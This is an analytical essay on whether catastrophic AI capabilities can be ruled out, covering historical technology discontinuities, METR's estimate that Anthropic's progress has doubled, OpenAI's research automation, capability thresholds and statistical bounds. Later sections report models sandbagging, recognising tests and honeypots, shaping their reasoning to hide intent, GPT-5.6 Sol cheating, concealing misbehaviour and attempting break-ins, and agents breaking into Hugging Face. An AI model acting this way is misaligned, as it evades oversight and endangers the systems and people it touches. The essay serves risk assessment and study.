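AI has a short history, so AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in other technologies, measuring them in years of progress at the previous rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the study's main results. Across 37 technological trends, Grace counted ten events that clearly produced more than a century's progress at once and another five that clearly produced between ten and a hundred years' progress. The study's main page (AI Impacts, 2015, last updated in 2021) lists the same ten large events and 53 that were smaller or less certain.

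One trend was the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic. According to a forum summary, *AI Impacts*, the first telegraph cable in 1858 was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, because ships had improved so slowly. That cable failed within weeks and regular service did not begin until 1866, so a jump in a record can come years before most people notice any difference.

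Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a jump in capability. Grace (2015) described the first ones as something like 6,000 years of progress in one step. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, which made it about 3,400 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram. The best chemical explosives of the time were less than twice as powerful as TNT. The bomb therefore improved on them roughly 2,000-fold, or by eleven doublings, which would take 6,000 years if explosives doubled in power about every 550 years.

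The size of the jump depends on the measure, as it does with emergent abilities. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed roughly as many people as the Hiroshima bomb, so a graph of deaths per raid would show no great jump that August. A graph of deaths per bomber would show an enormous one, because the attack on Tokyo took about 300 bombers and the Hiroshima bomb needed only one to carry it.

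Whether anyone could have predicted the atomic bomb depends on which evidence they followed. Trends in chemical explosives gave no warning, but physicists knew by 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. In a discussion of the essay *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one writer argues that physics was only part of the reason nuclear weapons arrived so suddenly, because building one also required large-scale production of uranium and plutonium. Anyone who could follow that production would have seen the bomb coming, but almost nobody could because the project was secret. Outsiders today have a similar problem with AI models that companies have not released.

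Years of progress are a poor unit for comparing these jumps with jumps in AI. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a 2,000-fold jump (about eleven doublings) would count as less than four years of progress, although the same ratio counted as 6,000 years for explosives. The time horizon would have to jump by 300 doublings, or 100 years of progress, to qualify as one of AI Impacts' large discontinuities. But a jump of only three years could invalidate even the longest exclusion in the previous section, which lasted two and a half years.

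### How the historical cases were chosen

The strongest objection to the study is that people went looking for abrupt changes. Discover reported that AI Impacts offered between $50 and $500 for good historical examples, and Grace thanked people who had earned these rewards. The 37 trends are therefore not a random sample of technologies, so finding ten large jumps in them does not show that more than a quarter of technologies jump.

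People can also make progress look like a jump by choosing the measure after the event. Many inventions look abrupt on some graph. Sending a message across the Atlantic, for example, is a narrow enough task for one new machine to transform. Similarly, after any AI release, somebody can find a benchmark on which the new model made a large jump.

The objection doesn't show that the jumps were unreal, and it can even support the view that they are rare. If a search that lasted several years and offered cash rewards found only ten clear jumps of more than a century's progress, there may not be many more among the technologies that historians have measured. Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, all with falling costs, have the opposite bias. The true frequency of jumps for an ordinary technology probably lies between the frequencies in the two collections.

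Even rare jumps can matter when the aim is to show that a probability is below 1%. Suppose AI Impacts' 37 trends covered an average of 200 years each. Ten large jumps in those 7,400 years is one every 740 years, or about a 0.7% chance that a given trend jumps within five years. If any of five abilities could lead to catastrophe, and their jumps were independent, the chance of at least one jump in that time would be about 3.3%. The way AI Impacts found its cases makes this estimate too high for an ordinary technology. But counting only jumps worth more than a century of progress makes it too low, because AI improves so fast that a jump worth a few years could be enough.

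## Whether AI research done by AI breaks the trend

People invented all the older technologies that AI Impacts studied, and until recently people also did nearly all AI research. The trends in AI capability therefore show what human researchers achieved with the staff and computers they had. AI systems now write code, monitor training runs and analyse experiments for the companies that build the next AI systems, so the speed of future research depends partly on AI capability, which is what forecasters are trying to predict.

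### A simple model

Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. Suppose AI does the research, so that research effort grows in proportion to *A*. The return to effort is λ, so doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate of *A* by $2^\lambda$. It is normally below one, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The rising difficulty of ideas is β. As the easy improvements run out, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by $2^\beta$. Together these give

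$$\text{growth rate of } A \;\propto\; A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling of *A* then takes $2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$ times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0.87 | 23 months |
| 0 | 1 | 40 months |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 81 months |

At +0.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 31 months. Nothing real can double infinitely many times, so some limit outside the model would have to slow growth before then, though perhaps not before the tenth doubling. The exponents are hard to estimate because AI has only recently begun to do a large share of the research, and a modest error in them can change the forecast time for ten doublings from two years to almost seven.

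The model leaves out computing power. Developers buy more chips and hire more people every year, so *A* would keep growing even if AI contributed nothing. Researchers also need chips to run experiments, so a researcher who has ideas ten times as fast but has the same number of chips will spend much of the day waiting.

Some delays don't shrink when research speeds up. Suppose each new model takes three months of research and then three months of training. Making the research ten times as fast would cut the cycle from six months to 3.3, and no further speed-up in research could bring it below three. Companies can partly avoid this by overlapping their training runs. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But researchers still have to wait to learn from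 one run before they can apply its lessons to another.

### Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models several feedback loops at once. It describes each link in a loop by its *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%, and multiplies the elasticities around the loop. If the product is 0.5, a 1% improvement in AI leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If the product is above 1, each round is larger than the last and the process sustains itself.

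In the simple model the product is λ/β. If chips and staff keep growing at a steady rate, the pace of progress eventually settles at

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda/\beta}$$

times what it would have been without the feedback. A product of 0.5 doubles the pace, 0.75 quadruples it and 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. A loop can therefore be too weak to sustain itself and still ruin a forecast that ignores it. The pace also rises gradually towards its new level, so progress can accelerate for some time without any prospect of running away.

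*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a similar reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress becomes harder. This number can exceed one at any level of capability, and before any acceleration is visible. It could be the missing equivalent of *k* in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. Using it would require measuring how far each improvement carries over into the next system, how long a development cycle takes and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

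Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening. They also say AI might get better at benchmarks of AI research without getting better at most other valuable work. In that case, a capability index could accelerate while the abilities needed for an extreme scenario hardly changed. Their paper dates from September 2026, two months before the most detailed evidence from inside a company.

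### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published that evidence on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It had spent eleven weeks with the company, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge.

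The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with 1.3 and 3 times both plausible. At 1.9 times the old pace, a capability that was two years away would arrive in about thirteen months. The confidence interval gives a range of nine to sixteen months.

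Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave speed-up factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first possibility would make the speed-up look too large. For example, if Anthropic's old pace was 36% faster than recorded, the speed-up factor falls from 1.9 to 1.4.

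METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work in informal polls. Those using the best internal model said on average that they were about twelve times as productive as without AI, double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) explains that METR gave these answers very little weight because people had answered without much thought and because a gain in one person's productivity is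 not the same as a gain in the company's.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

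In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) objects that the public got a verdict without the evidence. He also cites Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. Readers of the public version could easily have thought the company was much further from two than it was.

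The missing evidence might support METR's conclusion or weaken it. METR says that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to interpret it. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also report some disagreement within METR's team. An outsider should therefore treat the factor of two as the opinion of well-informed people, which is better than a guess but weaker than a result others can reproduce.

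Faster research does not by itself make the current models dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What a doubled pace would require

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate, asking how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. She did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

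1. Progress comes from better software and from more training computation. If each used to contribute half, and computation grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in software is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by computing power. Tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labour.
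3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After some months at the higher pace, researchers need still more help to keep it up.

Cotra estimates a factor of roughly ten, with a lot of uncertainty. She compares it to every researcher getting ten days of work done each day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because people in large teams get in one another's way.

Her factor is close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff reported, but this could be luck, since the result depends heavily on the second step. Tripling software progress takes about 4.3 times the labour if labour matters three times as much as computing power, but 81 times if computing power matters three times as much as labour. Erdil expected a long wait for an intelligence explosion because he thought experiments would hold researchers back. If METR is right, either experiments matter less than he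 thought, or AI is also helping Anthropic get more out of each one.

Thomas Kwa of METR had earlier made a more cautious estimate. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good as the old, every standard economic model Kwa (2026) tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. He notes that others at METR disagree. By Cotra's reasoning, doubling the labour would speed up software progress 1.4-fold and total progress only 1.2-fold. Kwa's lower limit is therefore compatible with METR's result but far too low to explain it.

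AI can also speed up individual researchers much more than it speeds up a whole company. Suppose AI makes 80% of a project's tasks ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The project goes 3.6 times as fast, and it could never go more than five times as fast, however good AI became at those tasks. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI says it expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort for this reason. It adds that computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles shrink.

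METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic and saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power, including the power used for experiments, would seriously hold back progress over the next twelve months. But its view changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in the conclusion. As Zvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, the part that would help most in judging how long the acceleration can last.

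### OpenAI's smaller change

OpenAI has made more of its evidence public, and the results are less dramatic. Its second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), released on 18 November, gives the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models.

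Use of the agents grew even faster, with agent work per researcher increasing elevenfold from May to October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Yet the models improved only about 17% faster than the general trend. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's index, compared with Epoch AI's own figure of 14 points a year since late 2024.

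OpenAI warns that part of the rise in success rates may reflect a change in which tasks researchers give to agents. If half the tasks are monitoring and half are the difficult coding work, the success rates above give an overall rate of 52%. If researchers notice that agents do better at monitoring and make it 80% of what they delegate, the overall rate rises to 68% with no improvement in the model. Success rates could also understate improvement if researchers trust better models with harder work. OpenAI could remove this bias by testing successive models on the same sample of real tasks.

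In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the most advanced coding agents for three months. If sixty people with agents do as much as a hundred without, agents multiply labour by about 1.7. Applying Cotra's first two steps gives a rise of about 15% in the overall pace, close to the 17% on the index. The survey is weak evidence, though, because the question was hypothetical and some respondents may have imagined going back to older agents instead of having none.

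OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, credits the company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). But he thinks AI could help discover improvements in the main stage of training as early as 2027. Researchers in that area said the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with an agent, and one of them credited the agent with key insights.

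The difference between the two companies may be real, but their figures are not directly comparable. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas the 14 points describe the best models from any developer, over a period that includes the months since August 2025. If progress sped up during those months, the 14 points already include some of the speed-up, so OpenAI's 17% is too low. OpenAI may also have slowed down because it paused part of its training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face and restricted work on Astra.

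The indexes may also contain different tasks. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's has more coding and agent work, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics for the strongest models. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding agents could start a feedback loop. But if AI companies are mainly automating the skills they test, an index full of coding tasks will exaggerate how much other abilities have sped up. Naam says Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot yet check whether his criticism of METR's charts applies to Anthropic, which has the largest reported speed-up.

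### A faster pace or a continuing acceleration

METR's estimate covers a single year, and even if it is exactly right, progress could follow several paths afterwards. If AI gave researchers a fixed amount of help, progress would jump and then gradually slow towards its old pace as ideas became harder to find. If the help grew just fast enough to offset that difficulty, progress would stay about twice as fast as before. If it grew faster than that, progress would keep accelerating. In the extreme case, described in Cotra's subtitle, naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

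We can't tell from Anthropic's polls which of these is happening. Staff estimates of their own speed-up doubled in a few months, but the estimates should rise with either runaway feedback or a steady pace, since Cotra's third step shows that even a steady pace needs more and more help from AI. A rising number of agents or lines of code doesn't distinguish the two cases either, for the same reason.

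The overall pace is more informative. In the past year, Anthropic made progress that would have taken about 1.9 years at the old pace. The next twelve months will bring another 1.9 years of progress if the pace holds steady, or about 3.6 if it rises again by the same factor. The confidence interval on METR's measurement runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a measurement of similar quality next autumn could probably show whether the pace had risen again. Six months may be too short, since Epoch AI could not distinguish several accelerating curves over that period.

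METR or Anthropic could learn something sooner by comparing the first and second halves of the past year, if they also separated the causes. The total might stay steady even as AI's contribution grew, if the other causes that METR saw in late 2025 faded.

A slowdown in the supply of chips would be another useful test. Progress would slow along with growth in computing power and staff if the feedback were too weak to sustain itself, but a self-sustaining loop would keep progress accelerating unless a shortage of chips for experiments weakened it. It would also help to know whether AI is advancing outside the benchmarks. METR's *Notes* describe how Cunningham and his colleague Nate Rush have begun looking for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

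A forecaster who wants to rule something out for the coming year can't wait for these results. A dangerous capability that is three years away at the old pace would arrive in about nineteen months at a steady 1.9 times that pace, but within twelve if the acceleration compounds. To put the chance of its arrival this year below 1%, the forecaster has to put the chance of compounding below about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation is a reason to think compounding is unlikely, but it is a rough estimate of loops that appear to be strengthening, so it can't support a figure that low.

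## What capability tests can exclude in practice

A forecaster who wants to rule something out for a year has to guess how fast AI will improve in that time. A developer can make the smaller claim that its newest model lacks a certain dangerous ability and that its models will still lack it when the next test is due. OpenAI and Anthropic make such claims about their major models and use them to decide which safeguards each model needs.

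### The steps and what they assume

Such claims start from a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance in its safety policy and ties to safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold makes known kinds of severe harm significantly more likely and needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

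1. The developer names a threshold that a model would have to cross before it could cause the harm. This assumes that the thresholds cover every route to the harm.
2. It chooses tests, and a score below which it will treat the ability as absent. This assumes that a model with the ability would score higher.
3. It tries to draw the best possible performance out of the model, which developers call *elicitation*. OpenAI uses a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best tools available. This assumes that attackers won't find much better methods and that the model isn't holding back.
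4. It leaves a margin below the threshold for better prompting, better tools and further training. This assumes that the margin is larger than the improvement before the next test.
5. It tests again before the margin runs out. This assumes that it tests every model that could do the harm, including those that only its own staff use.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is far less than an extreme scenario, so a sound negative finding would rule out smaller harms as well as extreme ones along the routes it covers. But OpenAI only sets thresholds for abilities it can measure and connect to a plausible path to harm. It put an AI's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown on a separate list for further research.

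A safety margin measured in time horizons can run out quickly. In November 2025 METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range up to 5 hours 50 minutes, about 2.2 times the estimate. Suppose danger began at eight times the estimate, or three doublings away. Measurement error could account for 1.1 of those doublings, and better tools might account for another. If horizons doubled every four months, the remaining 0.9 doublings would take less than four months.

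METR's own conclusion about future models held for about that long. After testing GPT-5 in August 2025, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated research or through AI systems copying themselves out of control. It later judged the November model to be the kind of low-risk improvement it had expected.

Elicitation is harder to allow for, because nobody knows what the testers failed to try. OpenAI regards any single elicitation attempt as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", so the developer also has to judge how much its tests missed.

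### Cybersecurity

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. It placed later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High but not Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of test results. METR had published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol six weeks before the announcement. The finding that Sol was below Critical may well have been correct, but it soon no longer indicated what OpenAI's best model could do.

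On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned Astra might have seen some of this material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also set it to work on a hardened browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

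No number of failed tests can establish that a model lacks an ability, though a few successes can establish that it has one. This is why developers find it much easier to conclude with confidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold than that it remains below one.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, then judged them sufficient. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the protections might also interrupt legitimate work. Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer can no longer say that it lacks the ability, so the argument that it is safe depends on such protections.

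### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic has a similar pair of thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July.

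The second finding has become harder to defend. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June, it called its negative finding on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic depends on tests that take a lot of human work. It knows of no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

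The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model reaches the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be one, but the admission that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers would be harder to reconcile with a finding that the model fell below the threshold under the old wording. Comparing findings over time therefore requires checking whether the threshold has changed.

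Even when the threshold stays fixed, a result can be too close to it to show which side the model is on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, give or take 13 points. That was 2.53 times as high, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times. But reaching the threshold would have taken a score of 70%, which is well within the margin of error. Although every participant made critical mistakes, Anthropic gave the model stronger safeguards because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

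### Sixteen members of staff

The same report claimed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, because Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, was far from able to do all the work of the company's researchers. The test results gave this claim only limited support.

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | solved about 21 of 45 on average |
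| First set of AI research tasks | at or near the maximum on most |
| Second set of AI research tasks | 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | nobody thought it could soon replace an entry-level researcher |
| Pace of improvement across models | fairly steady, but with low confidence |

The model had scored above the threshold meant to rule out the ability, so the assessment relied heavily on the survey. Respondents had to say whether better tools could, within three months and with a probability above 50%, turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Someone who put the chance at 40% would have had to answer no. Even sixteen definite answers of no would be compatible with up to 17% of all technical staff thinking the answer was yes.

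METR reviewed the claim in May 2026 and criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In a trial with early-2025 tools, it had found that experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it was making them faster. If staff overestimated AI in the same way, they would be too willing to say that a model could replace a colleague, which might make a survey in which nobody said so more convincing. But the possibility of such bias is a reason not to base a conclusion about catastrophe on staff opinions.

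METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, and that could also be dangerous. The objection looks well founded, because METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled while people still worked on its research. In its July assessment of Opus 5, Anthropic does address the two possibilities separately, saying that the model is not close to replacing researchers and has not caused a dramatic acceleration.

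METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report, but by May it also had the results of its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. Three months of uneventful use is good evidence about a model, but a developer doesn't have that evidence when it decides whether to release the model. If the model were dangerous, the evidence from its use would be the harm it caused.

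### A trial that found no significant effect

The largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology seems reassuring at first. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models from summer 2025, with some of their safety filters switched off.

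Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been the higher one. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

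With so few successes, the trial was too small to exclude the effect that forecasters had expected. Before it began, experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the trial's confidence interval. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

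After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers decided to combine the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers monitored. AI most likely helped a little, rather than not at all.

The trial does limit how high the absolute success rate could be. Four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded, so the true rate for people like them is unlikely to be above about 13%, roughly half what the forecasters had predicted. But most participants were undergraduates with four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, since newer models and more capable users might do much better. On the other hand, the researchers had simplified some tasks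 and supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

### When scores exaggerate

The trial also supports the opposite complaint, that tests make AI look more dangerous than it is. The best models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, yet they made no clear difference to how many beginners completed the work. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and the beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

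In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified. A change can pass every check and still be hard to maintain or fail to fit the rest of the project.

If tests are easier than real work, a low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a high score is only weak evidence that it has it. This helped developers rule out capabilities while their models scored low. Now that models score high, a developer who wants to rule out a capability has to show that the real task is sufficiently harder than the test, which usually takes an experiment with people. Such experiments are slow. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, by which time AI companies had released stronger models.

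The gap also depends on who is using the model. A trained biologist could spot many of the mistakes that stopped the beginners, so evidence that AI helps beginners little does not rule out that it helps experts a lot. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes the company's shift from relying on fixed scores that rule an ability in or out towards an overall judgement of risk. This shift is probably unavoidable once models get top scores on the tests, but outsiders find it harder to check a judgement than a score.

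### Models that recognise a test

A negative result is also weaker evidence if the model detects that it is being tested, because it may deliberately do badly, which is called *sandbagging*. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either find a way to overcome sandbagging or assume that the model's true ability is at the top of a cautious range.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and its test would reveal the ability 90% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that a model with the ability would recognise the test and hide the ability. The test would then reveal the ability only 72% of the time, and a negative result would leave a chance of about 1.5%, so the developer could no longer rule out the ability at the 1% level.

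Models are getting better at recognizing tests. A METR study from November 2026 used AI agents to explore 36 tests of capability and 19 tests of alignment. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or they noticed a *honeypot*, a planted temptation to misbehave. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes Anthropic acknowledging that this model could often tell a test from real use even when it didn't mention the difference. He agreed with the company that this was not yet distorting the results much.

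When a model recognises a test, findings about its good behaviour suffer more than findings about the limits of its abilities. To look well behaved, it only has to behave well while it thinks people are watching. To conceal an ability, it also has to fail convincingly at tasks it could do, and have some reason to. Testers can look for such a reason in the model's written reasoning, provided that the model doesn't control what it writes there. METR reported in April 2026 that four models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning only 2.9% of the time on average, and 8.8% after a small amount of extra training. Both rates are low, but the increase shows that models can be taught to control their reasoning.

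In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated and concealed its misbehaviour so visibly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This argument is sound within its limits, but it leaves a developer with no test result that would be clearly good news. METR thinks settling the matter requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide.

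### Access and conduct

Even a correct finding about a model's capability does not show how much harm the model will do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, although OpenAI had not placed any model at the Critical level at the time. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. It believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the harm depended on the safeguards in place as well as the agents' abilities.

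The incident also shows that elicitation can make a test more dangerous than the finished product, because testers remove the model's refusals and give it powerful tools to find out the most it can do. OpenAI has since tightened the isolation and monitoring of its test environments. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats internal development and testing as a source of risk in its own right.

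OpenAI then used the hardest tasks from the same cybersecurity test to build honeypots. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs. Astra, which is better at such attacks, never tried. A more capable model can therefore be less dangerous in a particular setting, if it behaves in real use as it did here. It may not, because METR has found that recent models often notice honeypots. METR has begun exploring tests of what systems are likely to do, as well as what they could do.

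A developer can also change who has access to a model after testing it. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment if, for example, the company starts letting customers train the model further or publishes its weights (the numbers needed to run a copy). Publishing the weights is the hardest case, because the developer can't withdraw the model if somebody later draws out an ability the tests missed.

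## How small a probability the evidence can support

Developers have released hundreds of AI models without causing an extreme scenario. This record is evidence that releases are fairly safe, and statisticians have a simple way to work out how much it proves. Let *p* be the chance that a single release leads to disaster. If all releases are equally risky and independent of one another, the chance of *n* harmless releases in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

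$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical *rule of three*, the risk per release could still be as high as 1% after 300 harmless releases. A bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 harmless releases, and a bound of one in a million takes three million. The true risk may be much lower, or even zero, but the record alone can't show that.

Counting something more numerous than releases does not help. If people have had a billion harmless conversations with chatbots, the upper bound on the risk is three in a billion per conversation. But if they have another billion next year, the chance that at least one leads to disaster could be as high as 95%. To keep that chance below 1%, past use would have to be about 300 times as large as future use, and people use AI more every year. Counting years does not help either, because the four years since the release of ChatGPT are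 compatible with a risk of up to 53% a year.

The rule also assumes that the next system will be like the earlier ones. An engineer who has watched 300 cars cross a bridge has learned little about whether it will hold a tank. Suppose the risk has doubled every ten releases. Most of the 300 models were then much safer than the newest, so together they provide only as much evidence as 15 releases at the present level of risk. The bound for the newest model is then about 18%.

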